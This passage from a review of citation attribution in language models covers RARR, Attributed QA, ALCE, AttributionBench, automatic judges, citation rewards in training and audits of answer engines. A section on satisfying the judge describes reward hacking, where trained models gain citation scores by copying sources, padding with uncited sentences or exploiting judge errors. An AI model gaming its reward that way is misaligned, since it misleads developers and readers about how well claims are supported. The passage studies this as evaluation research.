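Some of RARR's edits introduce new errors. One passage correctly said that a television series ran on NBC from 1988 to 1992. RARR found a page inviting people to watch the series on MeTV, a channel that shows repeats, and changed the network to MeTV but kept the dates. Another passage said that Homer Simpson has five fingers and so needs only one hand to count to five. RARR found a source showing that he has four and corrected the number, but kept the conclusion, which no longer follows.

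The researchers also had PaLM answer the original questions from the revised texts. RARR's edits raised accuracy by roughly 5% on the factual questions. All three editors lowered accuracy on the reasoning questions, by up to 2.6%, perhaps because of mistakes like the one about Homer's fingers.

### Three ways to source a short answer

*Attributed Question Answering* (Bohnet, Tran and colleagues, 2022) directly compared searching before writing an answer with searching afterward, which RARR's tests can't do. Each system had to return a short answer and one Wikipedia paragraph that supports it. Five trained raters applied AIS to each result for 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, and the majority decided. This is a firmer basis than GopherCite's 115 questions. Bohnet and colleagues point out that the GopherCite team had started with 307 questions and kept only those 115.

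In the retrieve-then-read system, a dual encoder finds 50 paragraphs for the question and another model picks the best. A reader model with 3 billion parameters answers from that paragraph, and the system cites it. In the post-hoc system, PaLM answers without retrieving any documents. The dual encoder then searches with the combined question and answer, and the system cites the highest-ranked paragraph that contains the answer's exact words.

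For the remaining approach, the researchers trained PaLM to write an answer and the address of a Wikipedia page from memory, much as DSI writes a docid. Word matching then selects a paragraph from the page. The table also includes versions in which an automatic judge chooses the paragraph, and a low-resource post-hoc version that uses word matching and only 64 example questions.

| System | Answer matches the reference | Attributable (AIS) |
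|---|---|---|
| Retrieve-then-read | 41.1% | 65.5% |
| Retrieve-then-read, judge picks the paragraph | **53.3%** | **71.4%** |
| Post-hoc retrieval | 49.5% | 55.6% |
| Post-hoc retrieval, judge picks the paragraph | 49.5% | 59.0% |
| Post-hoc retrieval, cheap version | 39.5% | 48.6% |
| Model names the page | 50.1% | 46.0% |

The AIS figures have a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the 10-point gap between basic retrieve-then-read and post-hoc retrieval is very unlikely to be due to chance. Post-hoc retrieval scored lower even though its model, PaLM, is 180 times the size of the reader model and matched the reference answers more often. A likely reason is that PaLM answers before the search begins, and if its answer is wrong, there may be no paragraph to support it. The reader model can take its answer from the retrieved paragraph, and AIS gives that answer full credit even when the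 paragraph is mistaken.

The advantage of searching first also depends on the retriever. When the researchers replaced the dual encoder with BM25 word matching, retrieve-then-read scored 48.5% and post-hoc retrieval 49.1%, a difference well within the margin of error. A question often lacks the words that appear in the right paragraph, and adding the answer to the query, as post-hoc retrieval does, makes a match more likely. This probably helps a crude retriever more than a good one.

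Having PaLM name the page scored lowest, but only 2.6 points behind the low-resource post-hoc version. It did not search Wikipedia as a whole, so the result is more impressive than its ranking suggests.

### Does it matter where the claim came from?

The argument against post-hoc attribution is that a system that looks for support will tend to find some, so the link doesn't show where the claim came from and may be only weak evidence that it is true. Suppose PaLM writes from memory that the Carrow Head lamp changed in 1931, and a search then finds the one museum page that agrees. If three other pages give 1934, a search built around "1931" could easily miss them.

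*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which identifies a source that supports a statement, from contributive attribution, which identifies a source that influenced it. Post-hoc retrieval can provide only the corroborative kind.

Gao and colleagues encountered the search problem themselves with a passage claiming that California produces the most peaches of any US state. Searching with that sentence returned an article that supported the claim. RARR's usual method produced a neutral question, "Which state produces the most peaches?", and found a newer article saying that South Carolina had overtaken California. This led to a better correction but a lower combined score, because RARR had to change the text.

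Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, tested the effect of slanted searches on 500 claims. Their automatic fact-checker has a language model write an imaginary article about a claim, then looks for real documents that resemble it. They asked for one article supporting each claim and another refuting it. Only 42% of the documents that either search returned appeared in both. Yet the final verdicts hardly changed, which suggests that a slanted search does limited damage if a later step weighs the evidence and can reject the claim. RARR's agreement check is such a step, but the post-hoc system that Bohnet and colleagues tested has no equivalent and only looks for a paragraph containing the answer.

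Finding support through search is also harder than the objection implies. In Bohnet and colleagues' test, the post-hoc system failed to provide support for 44% of questions. That figure doesn't measure how often the system found support for false answers, which a sceptic would want to know.

The reply to the point about origin is that a reader checking the year needs a page that gives it, whether or not the model ever read that page. People similarly look up a reference for a fact they remember before publishing it. This reply seems right for anyone who only wants to check a claim, but it doesn't deal with the three pages that give 1934, because RARR counts a claim as attributed if any source supports it. Gao and colleagues suggest that some uses would need a stricter rule that also requires that no source contradict the claim.

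A citation added while the model writes doesn't prove that the answer came from that source either. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) describes a test for citations that merely match a passage's wording. Researchers paste words from an answer into a passage the answer didn't cite and check whether the citation moves to that passage.

Defenders of post-hoc attribution can also point out that an editor can delete claims that no source supports. RARR seldom does this, but *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) tested the effect of deletion. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote short research briefs on 63 topics, and an automatic judge found that the cited sources supported 43.7% of the cited claims. Deleting unsupported claims raised the supported share to 68.9%. Rewriting weak claims or finding new citations for them worked about as well.

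Deletion also made the briefs leave out more of the relevant literature. Each topic came from a real paper, and the share of that paper's sources cited in the briefs fell from 38.5% in the original drafts to 26.7% after deletion. In a separate test with longer briefs, Chaganti showed the model 1,500 characters of each source instead of 400 before it wrote. Support rose from 44.6% to 58.1%, and the briefs cited almost the same share of the relevant papers as before. For a small model, showing it more of each source beforehand may be a better first step than repairing the text later. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that repairs can also do harm, because an editor can replace a supported clause while fixing the one next to it.

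### Citing during or after writing

Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared the two approaches on four datasets, using the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model for nearly every method. They checked citations against a list of reference sources for each item. Their correctness measure combines the share of a system's citations that are on the list with the share of the list that the system cites. Coverage is the share of listed sources that appear in the response. The table compares the versions of each approach that use ordinary retrieval.

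| Dataset | Correctness, during | Correctness, after | Coverage, during | Coverage, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (general questions) | 31.9% | **34.0%** | 34.0% | **62.0%** |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | **16.7%** | 9.3% | 57.7% | **78.0%** |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | **28.2%** | 27.2% | 80.2% | **81.4%** |
| FEVER (single claims to verify) | **76.9%** | 67.1% | 70.2% | **75.4%** |

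Citing afterwards gave better coverage on every dataset and worse correctness on three of the four, though the differences on scientific papers were tiny. More elaborate methods made the trade-off sharper on FEVER, where citing during writing reached 93.7% correctness but only 27.2% coverage, while citing afterwards reached 76.6% correctness and 74.4% coverage.

Using a retriever often mattered more than whether the system added citations during or after writing. On FEVER, adding a retriever raised correctness from 27.2% to 76.9% when citing during writing, and from 21.2% to 67.1% when citing afterwards.

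The coverage figures may be unreliable. Saxena and colleagues define coverage in nearly the same way as recall, yet one post-hoc method scored 74.8% for coverage and 31.8% for recall on the same dataset. Another post-hoc method, with no retrieval step, scored 88.1% for correctness on ALCE, more than double any other method's score on that dataset. The paper includes no explanation for this gap.

Post-hoc citation also did better in human ratings. Two library specialists found evidence for every claim in 78% of the post-hoc answers and 69% of the others. But they found invented citations, or citations to sources outside the reference collection, in 37% of the post-hoc answers and 41% of the others. Saxena and colleagues recommend starting with post-hoc citation in high-stakes work, though these error rates make it hard to recommend either approach for a hospital.

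Which approach works better also seems to depend on how much material there is to search. Yeginbergen and colleagues also tested post-hoc search. With Gemma-3-12B on general questions, its quotes scored 75.1 for overlap with the right evidence, against 30.0 for constrained decoding and 12.4 for prompting. On biomedical questions it scored 16.8, lower than both other methods. The general questions had an average of 1.6 documents each, compared with five for the biomedical ones, so the search had less chance of picking the wrong document.

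The same thing can happen with video. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) reports that post-hoc citation helped on one set of videos by finding sources for descriptive details that the model had left uncited. On another set, it often linked technical steps to introductory frames, which the paper calls "Citation Salad". In one example, a statement about the current in a circuit had correctly cited an oscilloscope reading at 3:45. Post-hoc citation split the statement into pieces and added citations to 0:10, 1:05 and 1:20.

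Some newer systems combine the two approaches. In *MegaMem* (2026), the model reads retrieved passages and writes its answer, and a separate step then identifies which passages support it. This step reduced the average number of listed documents from 5.00 to 2.31 without changing the quality of the answers. It can cite only documents that the model was given, but the model may still have answered from memory.

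## ALCE and AttributionBench: measuring whether citations support claims

People gave the AIS ratings in the tests of RARR and Attributed QA, but human checking is expensive. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cites a cost of about $1 to check one answer against one reference. Scoring thousands of answers during training therefore requires an automatic judge, a model that decides whether a passage supports a statement. The early judges were mostly entailment models, trained to predict whether one text implies another.

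Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one that created RARR, built a benchmark around such a judge in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. The benchmark, ALCE (Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation), takes 1,000 questions from each of three datasets: ASQA (ambiguous factual questions that need several short answers), QAMPARI (questions whose answers are lists) and ELI5. A system must find 100-word passages in a fixed collection and write an answer that cites up to three of them per statement. Because the collection is fixed, other researchers can repeat the test, which they couldn't do with systems that relied on Bing or Google.

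### How ALCE scores an answer

ALCE treats each sentence of an answer as one statement, or each item if the answer is a list. It checks statements with a model called TRUE, a version of T5 with 11 billion parameters. The model's output, written φ(text, statement), is 1 if the text implies the statement and 0 if it doesn't.

For citation recall, the judge reads all the passages cited for a statement together. If statement sᵢ cites the set of passages Cᵢ, then

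recall(sᵢ) = 1 if Cᵢ is not empty and φ(Cᵢ joined together, sᵢ) = 1, and 0 otherwise

The answer's citation recall is the average over its statements.

For citation precision, ALCE tests each citation alone and then leaves it out. A citation c is irrelevant if both of these hold:

φ(c, sᵢ) = 0

φ(Cᵢ without c, sᵢ) = 1

A citation is irrelevant if its passage can't support the statement alone and the other cited passages support the statement without it. A citation scores 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation isn't irrelevant. The answer's citation precision is the average score of its citations.

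Suppose a system writes five statements about a fictional lighthouse at Carrow Head, using five passages. Passage 1 says that the lighthouse was first lit in 1868. Passage 2 says that it switched to electric light in 1934, and passage 3 says that every other lighthouse on that coast had electric light by 1930. Passage 4 reports the harbour board's vote in 1931, and passage 5 describes the keepers' cottages.

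| Statement | Citations | What the judge finds | Recall | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrow Head lighthouse was first lit in 1868. | [1] | Passage 1 supports it | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Carrow Head lighthouse was the last on its coast to go electric. | [2][3] | The two passages support it only together | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Carrow Head lighthouse went electric in 1934. | [2][4] | Passage 2 supports it alone, and passage 4 does not | 1 | 1 of 2 |
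| The keepers left Carrow Head in 1970. | [5] | Passage 5 doesn't say when they left | 0 | 0 of 1 |
| Carrow Head lighthouse opens to visitors in summer. | none | There is nothing to check | 0 | none |

Three of the five statements pass, so recall is 3/5, or 60%. Four of the six citations count, so precision is 4/6, or about 67%. In the second statement, the two passages support the claim only together, so both count. In the third, passage 4 does not support the statement alone, and the statement is still supported without it, so passage 4 is irrelevant.

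ALCE doesn't require the smallest possible set of citations. If two passages each support a statement alone, both count. Gao and colleagues chose this rule because people often cite more than one source for an important claim, such as medical advice.

The rule works less well when passages support only part of a statement. Suppose the second statement also cited a passage 6 that repeats what passage 3 says about the other lighthouses. Leaving out either 3 or 6 makes no difference, and neither supports the statement alone, so ALCE marks both as irrelevant. Only one of the three citations counts, even though the extra source made the statement better supported. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their judge can't detect partial support. The people who checked ALCE's scores could, and they gave credit to a citation that partly supported a statement if all the passages cited for it together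 supported it fully.

The definition of precision can change which model seems to cite best. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scores seven models with ALCE's metric and with a revised one. In one set of tests, Llama-2-7B had the highest precision under ALCE's metric, at 61.6%, and GPT-3.5 had the lowest, at 39.5%. Under the revised metric, Llama-2-7B fell to sixth, with 70.3%, and GPT-3.5 rose to fourth, with 72.3%. Recall changed by less than five points for every model.

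### ALCE's results in 2023

The table gives citation recall and precision for some of the systems Gao and colleagues tested. In every row except the last, the model was given three or five retrieved passages and wrote its answer with citations. In the last row, ChatGPT answered without retrieved passages, and a program then added the best-matching passage to each statement as a citation.

| System | ASQA | ELI5 | QAMPARI |
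|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 73.6 / 72.5 | 51.1 / 50.0 | 20.5 / 20.9 |
| GPT-4 | 68.5 / 75.6 | 44.0 / 50.1 | 25.9 / 27.0 |
| Llama-2-Chat, 70 billion parameters | 62.9 / 61.3 | 38.3 / 37.9 | 15.1 / 15.6 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion parameters | 10.6 / 15.4 | 3.1 / 5.3 | 6.7 / 7.1 |
| ChatGPT from memory, citations added afterwards | 26.7 / 26.7 | 15.5 / 15.5 | 10.0 / 10.0 |

According to the judge, about half of ChatGPT's sentences on ELI5 were not fully supported by the passages they cited. GPT-4 was not clearly better with five passages, but it did better with 20. The original LLaMA could copy facts from the passages but often cited the wrong passage or none.

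Recall and precision are identical in the last row because they amount to the same check when every statement has exactly one citation. The answers in that row covered more of the expected content on ELI5 than ChatGPT's answers from retrieved passages did (18.6% against 12.0%), but they were hard to match with a passage because their wording often resembled nothing in the collection.

ALCE remained difficult for later open models. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports a recall of 61.4% and a precision of 58.1% for Llama-3.1-70B. The paper also reports that, with a small add-on, an 8-billion-parameter model cited sources for the same answers with lower recall (54.8%) but higher precision (65.9%). Scores differ so much between ALCE's three datasets that a single pair of figures is only a rough guide to progress since 2023.

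### The mistakes automatic judges make

ALCE's judge gives a yes or no, which hides different kinds of failure. Yue and colleagues sort citations into three categories:

- **Attributable:** the reference fully supports the answer.
- **Extrapolatory:** the reference doesn't contain enough information to tell.
- **Contradictory:** the answer conflicts with the reference.

They found examples in answers from New Bing, Microsoft's search chatbot. It gave Germany's 2020 unemployment rate as 4.31%, but the page it cited gives 3.81%, which is a contradiction. It also said petrol in California had reached $6.34 a gallon, but the passage shown from the news story it cited gives only the national average, so that answer is extrapolatory and might still be true.

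The distinction is useful because a contradictory answer should be changed to match the page, unless the page is wrong, while an extrapolatory answer needs another source.

Real examples are expensive to label, so Yue and colleagues made training data for judges by altering question-answering datasets. One question asks which apostle had a thorn in his side, and comes with a passage about Paul. Changing the answer to Phillip creates a contradiction. So does keeping Paul as the answer and changing the name in the passage to John. Replacing the passage with one about the letter "thorn" in Old English makes the answer extrapolatory. The altered passage about John is a good test because a judge that relies on its own knowledge instead of the passage will accept "Paul". But when the researchers checked 50 of their artificial test examples, only 84% had the right label.

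Judges in these tests overlooked context and figures, and failed when a claim required arithmetic or logic. Yue and colleagues suggest training judges to rely more on the reference and giving them separate tools for calculation.

*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) gives a broader measure of how often judges are wrong. It combines seven datasets in which people had already decided whether evidence supports a claim, with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. Li, Yue and colleagues trained or prompted a range of models to tell the two apart and scored them with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "supported" and "unsupported". The F1 for a label is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's uses of that label that are correct and the share of true cases that it finds. Because macro-F1 counts both labels equally, a judge can't score well by approving everything.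 Guessing at random would score about 50%.

A version of GPT-3.5 trained on 13,322 of these examples scored 77.7% on average on test claims from the same four datasets it had trained on, and 81.9% on three others. GPT-4, without extra training but told to reason step by step, scored 73.3% and 78.9% respectively. Some much smaller models did as well or better after training, so using a larger model did not reliably improve results. Results also depended heavily on the subject. On ExpertQA, a set of specialist questions written by experts, no judge scored above 62%.

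The researchers then examined more than 300 errors made by GPT-3.5 when it explained its reasoning. In over 66% of them, the model had missed a detail in the claim or the evidence, or had failed to make an inference that a person would make. It could make this kind of error when checking a claim that the Carrow Head lamp changed in 1931 against a passage about a vote in 1931. Another 26.8% arose because the human annotators had seen a whole web page, while the model received only an extract from it. The annotators may have relied on a heading or paragraph that the extract left out, so the model could have been right about the text it was given.

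### How judge error changes a score

An imperfect judge can distort a system's score a great deal. Two rates describe a judge's errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is how often it marks a supported claim as supported, and the false positive rate (FPR) is how often it marks an unsupported claim as supported. If s is the share of claims that really have support, then

measured support = s × TPR + (1 − s) × FPR

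As an illustration, take a system with true support of 90%, and a judge with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20%. Out of 100 claims, the judge passes 72 of the 90 supported ones and 2 of the 10 unsupported ones:

0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.72 + 0.02 = 74%

The judge's errors make a good system look mediocre. Of the 26 claims the judge rejects, 18 are supported, so a developer who deleted every rejected claim would mostly delete supported ones. The errors also make systems look more alike. A second system with true support of 80% would score 68%, so a real gap of 10 points would shrink to 6.

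If the two rates were known, a researcher could reverse the formula:

s = (measured support − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

With the figures above, (0.74 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) gives back 90%. But the two rates change with the material. AttributionBench tested TRUE, ALCE's judge, without further training, and both rates can be calculated for each dataset from its error figures. The last two columns below apply those rates to two imaginary systems with true support of 90% and 50%.

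| Judge | Dataset | TPR | FPR | Measured score, true support 90% | Measured score, true support 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUE | LFQA | 64.2% | 2.4% | 58.0% | 33.3% |
| TRUE | HAGRID | 86.4% | 28.8% | 80.6% | 57.6% |
| TRUE | ExpertQA | 45.4% | 35.6% | 44.4% | 40.5% |
| GPT-4 | ExpertQA | 84.0% | 65.6% | 82.2% | 74.8% |

The same judge would give the better system 58% on one dataset and 81% on another. On ExpertQA, TRUE would give the two systems similar scores, and GPT-4 would give the worse one a high score. These rates come from deliberately balanced sets, and LFQA has only 168 test claims, so they won't apply exactly to other answers. They suggest that a score from an automatic judge means little unless someone has checked the judge on similar material.

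Gao and colleagues did check theirs. They had people rate the citations in a sample of answers from ASQA and ELI5. If the people's ratings are taken as correct, TRUE was right about 85.1% of statements when scoring recall and 77.6% of citations when scoring precision. The averages matched much better than this suggests. For ChatGPT's answers on ASQA, people measured a recall of 74.7% and ALCE measured 75.3%. Wrong passes and wrong failures had largely cancelled out, which happens when

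s × (1 − TPR) = (1 − s) × FPR

If a judge accepts 80% of supported citations and 20% of unsupported ones, its errors cancel only when half of the citations are truly supported. A judge that gives accurate averages for mediocre systems can therefore underrate good ones, and the problem grows as systems improve.

### Newer judges and human disagreement

More recent models are better at judging whether a source supports a claim. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 of them on claims from 14 benchmarks. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, did best, with a macro-F1 of 88.7% when given nine worked examples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 86.0% without examples. Adding examples helped nearly every model, and the researchers point out that earlier comparisons had usually left them out.

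Even o1 would underrate a good system. If its errors were spread evenly, with a TPR of 89% and an FPR of 11%, it would measure a true support rate of 90% as about 81%. o1 also did worse on complex evidence. It scored 93.2% on scientific claims checked against abstracts but 75.1% on a set that includes financial tables and structured data. These models date from early 2025 or before, and later models probably make fewer mistakes.

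Seo and colleagues also found that many apparent mistakes by judges were mistakes in the benchmarks. They ran four models on 1,749 claims and selected 344 cases where a model disagreed with the official label but gave reasoning that passed three further checks. Five of the researchers then examined these cases, spending about four minutes on each. The label was wrong in 117 cases, the case was ambiguous in 159, and the model was clearly at fault in 68. The mislabeled and ambiguous cases together make up about 16% of the whole collection.

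In one ambiguous example, from a news story about football, the claim mentioned the "Red Devils" and the article mentioned "United". Both names refer to Manchester United. A model that had learned this accepted the claim, but a person who didn't know it might have rejected it. Other cases depended on rounding, such as whether a source that gives 1000.3 supports a claim of 1000.

Two annotators examined each case and agreed on only 52.4% of them in the first round. These were the hardest cases, so people would agree much more often on ordinary claims. But no judge can score 100% against labels that two careful people would dispute. Removing ambiguous cases and correcting wrong labels also moved MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically for this task, from second to fifth among nine models.

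The corrected scores may be slightly too high. The researchers checked a label only when at least one model disagreed with it, so they would have missed any wrong label that all four models accepted. They had also already removed about 42% of the original examples because the statements were too vague to verify. The 16% therefore doesn't describe the original benchmarks, and real answers will contain vague sentences that a judge still has to score.

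In *CiteEval*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) question whether support is the right thing to measure. For example, a sentence about inertia might cite a science fiction script that explains the idea correctly, even though the system also retrieved a physics textbook. ALCE would give that citation the highest score. Their annotators instead read everything the system had retrieved and rated the citations for each statement from 1 to 5, considering missing, misleading and redundant citations and better sources that the system had not used.

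The annotators agreed fairly well on these ratings, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.774, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. ALCE's recall correlated poorly with the ratings, at 0.41 for single statements and 0.22 for whole answers. A judge that Xu and colleagues built from GPT-4o, which first lists the changes it would make to the citations, reached 0.73 and 0.67. ALCE's low figures are compatible with the good agreement that Gao and colleagues reported, because Gao's annotators rated support, while Xu's rated overall quality.

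Xu and colleagues also found that 13% of statements didn't draw on the retrieved passages. Some restated the question, some were conclusions drawn from earlier sentences, and some came from the model's memory. ALCE counts all of these as failures if they have no citation. Its judge also evaluates each sentence in isolation, so it can't resolve the pronoun in a later sentence such as "It went electric in 1934".

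### Training a model on citation scores

A judge that can score an answer can also train the model that wrote it. WebGPT's reward model learned from raters' overall preferences, so an unsupported sentence lowered the score only indirectly. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, used ALCE's measures as the reward. They started with Llama-2-7B, which rarely produced citations even when shown examples, and first trained it on answers written by ChatGPT. They then gave it three kinds of reward:

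- **Correctness:** +0.2 for each expected piece of information that the answer contains, and −0.2 for each that is missing.
- **Citation recall:** +0.2 for each sentence that its cited passages support, and −0.2 for each other sentence.
- **Citation precision:** +0.2 for each citation that counts under ALCE's rule, and −0.2 for each that doesn't.

The Carrow Head answer would receive 3 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.2 = +0.2 for recall and 4 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.2 = +0.4 for precision. The usual method in reinforcement learning would add up the rewards and apply the total at the end of the answer, which doesn't identify the sentence at fault. Huang and colleagues instead applied each recall reward at the end of its sentence and each precision reward at the closing bracket of its citation. The model would therefore receive −0.2 right after the sentence about the keepers.

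They also used sentence-by-sentence rejection sampling. The model keeps eight partial answers, writes two candidate next sentences for each, and retains the eight highest-scoring of the 16. The best finished answer becomes a training example. Rejection sampling worked better than reinforcement learning alone, and using one after the other worked best. Averaged over all measures, including correctness, the combined method beat ChatGPT by 4.0% on ASQA, 0.9% on QAMPARI and 10.6% on ELI5. Separate rewards for sentences and citations worked better than a single total reward in nearly every comparison.

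However, Huang and colleagues tested the trained model with the same measures they used as rewards, which weakens the main results. If TRUE tends to accept a certain kind of bad citation, training could teach the model to produce more citations of that kind, and its test scores would improve. The researchers also report that the training carried over to ExpertQA, but entailment judges are unreliable there.

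### DeepRubric's citation reward

Later developers applied similar rewards to research agents, which make many searches and write long cited reports. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, trained an agent with 8 billion parameters. Half of its reward came from rubrics, lists of points that a good report on the question should cover. The full formula is

reward = 0.5 × rubric + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citations + 0.1 × searches

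A 2026 open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, judged both the rubrics and the citations. For citations, a program splits the report into claims and the judge gives each one a score for recall and a score for precision:

| Check | Judge's finding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, claim with a citation | The cited text supports most of the claim | 1 |
| | It supports more than half, but a small part is missing or contradicted | 0.5 |
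| | It supports little or none of the claim | 0 |
| Recall, claim without a citation | The claim doesn't need one | 1 |
| | The claim needs one | 0 |
| Precision, claim with a citation | The cited text contains some of the claim's key points | 1 |
| | It is almost unrelated | 0 |
| Precision, claim without a citation | No check | 1 |

The claim's score is the harmonic mean of the two, like RARR's combined score. The average claim score makes up 60% of the citation reward. The other 40% depends on layout: whether the citations point to documents that the agent retrieved, whether the cited passages of the report are more than a few words long, how evenly the citations are spread, and whether there are at least six different citations.

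DeepRubric treats uncited claims more fairly than ALCE does, because it doesn't count an uncited linking sentence as a failure. But its standard for support is looser. Suppose the agent writes that the Carrow Head lighthouse "went electric in 1934, the first on that coast to do so", and cites a page that gives only the date. The claim fails under AIS, which requires support for the whole statement. Under DeepRubric, a judge could reasonably decide that the page supports most of the claim and give full marks. If the judge chose the middle rating, the claim would still score 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or about 0.67. The claim could get the same score if the page said that Carrow Head was the *last* on the coast, because the middle rating allows a small contradiction.

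The trained agent's citations improved. The researchers tested it on a benchmark of questions about scientific literature that has its own scoring, and the agent searched the live web instead of the training collection.

| Stage | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original model with search | 53.7% | 40.3% |
| After training on 200 example reports | 83.9% | 61.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 72.2% |

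Most of the gain came from the 200 examples written by GPT-5.1, before the agent received any citation reward. Reinforcement learning then added 7.6 points of precision and 10.8 of recall. This further gain can't all be credited to the citation reward, because the agent was learning from other rewards at the same time. In their main comparisons, Zhu and colleagues changed how they built the rubrics and kept the rest of the reward the same, so those comparisons don't isolate the effect of the citation reward.

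### Satisfying the judge without supporting the claim

A model trained on a judge's verdicts learns to produce whatever the judge accepts. Ideally that means supported claims, but the model can also raise its score in other ways.

The simplest way to get high citation scores is to copy a source, which would also have given an editor 100% attribution in the RARR tests. Gao and colleagues tried submitting the top search result as the answer, with a citation to itself, and then only its first two sentences. Both got almost perfect citation scores but did badly on one of ALCE's other two measures. The whole passage scored badly for fluency because it didn't read like a human answer, and the two sentences scored badly for correctness because they left out too much. A developer who used the citation scores alone as a reward would not penalize this copying.

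Padding may work on scores that give full marks to sentences that need no citation. Suppose a report has five claims with an average score of 0.6 under DeepRubric's rules. Adding five harmless linking sentences, each worth 1, raises the average to 0.8 without improving any citation. The total reward rises by 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.024. That is small, but the training method compares eight reports on the same question and favours the highest-scoring ones, so small differences can matter when the reports are otherwise alike. (The rubric might also penalize a padded report, so this is only a possibility.)

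A similar scoring rule in an earlier metric, LQAC, may have produced a misleading result. LQAC also gave top marks to statements that need no citation, and under it two LongCite models beat larger commercial ones. Under CiteEval's metric, which excludes such statements, LongCite-8B scored 0.56 and GPT-4o scored 0.90. LongCite-8B's answers averaged nearly nine statements, against about two for GPT-4o, and Xu and colleagues suggest that LQAC's scoring rule led it to overrate long answers.

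Choosing the highest-scoring answers also favours those that the judge overrates, as with WebGPT's best-of-64. A judge may therefore be good enough to evaluate a system but too weak to train one.

ALCE includes some direct evidence of this effect. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest citation recall, as measured by TRUE. People then rated the chosen answers without using TRUE.

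| Citation recall | One answer | Best of four | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, judge | 75.3% | 83.9% | 8.6 |
| ASQA, people | 74.7% | 79.3% | 4.6 |
| ELI5, judge | 52.8% | 63.0% | 10.2 |
| ELI5, people | 50.8% | 59.7% | 8.9 |

People also found the selected answers better supported, so the judge was useful for selecting answers. But on ASQA only about half of the measured gain was real, even with just four answers to choose from. Reinforcement learning optimizes much harder for the judge's score, so the gap between measured and real gains could grow as training continues, as it can with reward models trained on human preferences.

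Zhu and colleagues tested their rubrics for a related weakness. They took 750 reports and made a copy of each with three to five facts replaced by plausible errors, such as a wrong name or date. In 46 pairs, or about 1 in 16, the rubrics failed to give the original a higher score than the corrupted copy. More conventional rubrics, made from the question and a search, failed in 99 pairs. The citation reward might catch some of these errors, but its instructions tolerate a small contradiction, and a wrong date in a long sentence would be one.

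A developer can reduce these risks by testing the trained model with a judge that wasn't used in training, and by having people label a few hundred of the model's claims. At about $1 a claim, labelling costs little compared with training, and it gives the judge's two error rates for that model. The labelled claims have to come from the trained model's own answers, because training may have taught the model to make the mistakes that the judge misses.

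## Commercial answer engines: audit results and how readers use citations

An answer engine is a consumer product that searches the web and replies with a short cited answer. Auditors put questions to the live products, save the answers and compare the citations with the pages they link to. They work this way because outsiders can't see how the products choose pages or test them on a fixed collection, which is how ALCE tests systems.

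### The first large audit

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) audited Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat, using answers collected in February and March 2023. It left out ChatGPT and Google's Bard, which had no in-line citations at the time.

The researchers put 1,450 queries to each engine. Of these, 700 were real Google searches from Natural Questions. The other 750 included how-to searches, debate topics, essay questions from the entrance exam for All Souls College, Oxford, and questions from the ELI5 forum. They submitted some of the ELI5 questions as soon as they appeared on Reddit, so that no engine could find the original post and copy its replies.

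Thirty-four trained raters judged the answers. They first rated how fluent and how useful each answer seemed, on a scale from 1 to 5, and then applied the AIS standard to each sentence and its citations. The whole task took about four minutes per answer. One person rated each answer, except for a sample of 250 that three people rated. Any two of those three agreed more than 82% of the time.

These raters were stricter than WebGPT's, who accepted common knowledge without a source. Liu and colleagues wanted a citation for every statement about the world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because readers differ in what they find obvious.

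On average, the citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences (citation recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (citation precision).

| Engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Usefulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | **89.5%** | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | **68.7%** | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | **4.62** |

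YouChat lowers the average recall considerably because many of its statements had no citation. The other three engines have an average recall of 65.0%. NeevaAI declined to answer 22.7% of the queries, while the others answered nearly all of them, so its figures cover a smaller set of questions.

In many of the failures, the answer was probably close to what the cited page said. One answer said that the James Webb Space Telescope had "captured the first direct image of an exoplanet", and cited a NASA page. The page says that researchers had used the telescope to confirm an exoplanet for the first time, which is a much smaller achievement. Someone asking what the telescope had discovered would be unlikely to notice the difference without opening the page.

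Recall also depended on the type of question. It was 63.4% for Google searches with a short factual answer and 44.3% for the All Souls essay questions, which few web pages answer directly. Liu and colleagues suggest that when an engine finds no page that answers the question, it writes unsupported statements.

### Useful answers and precise citations

The engines with more precise citations tended to get lower usefulness ratings, with a correlation of −0.96 (−1 is a perfect inverse relationship).

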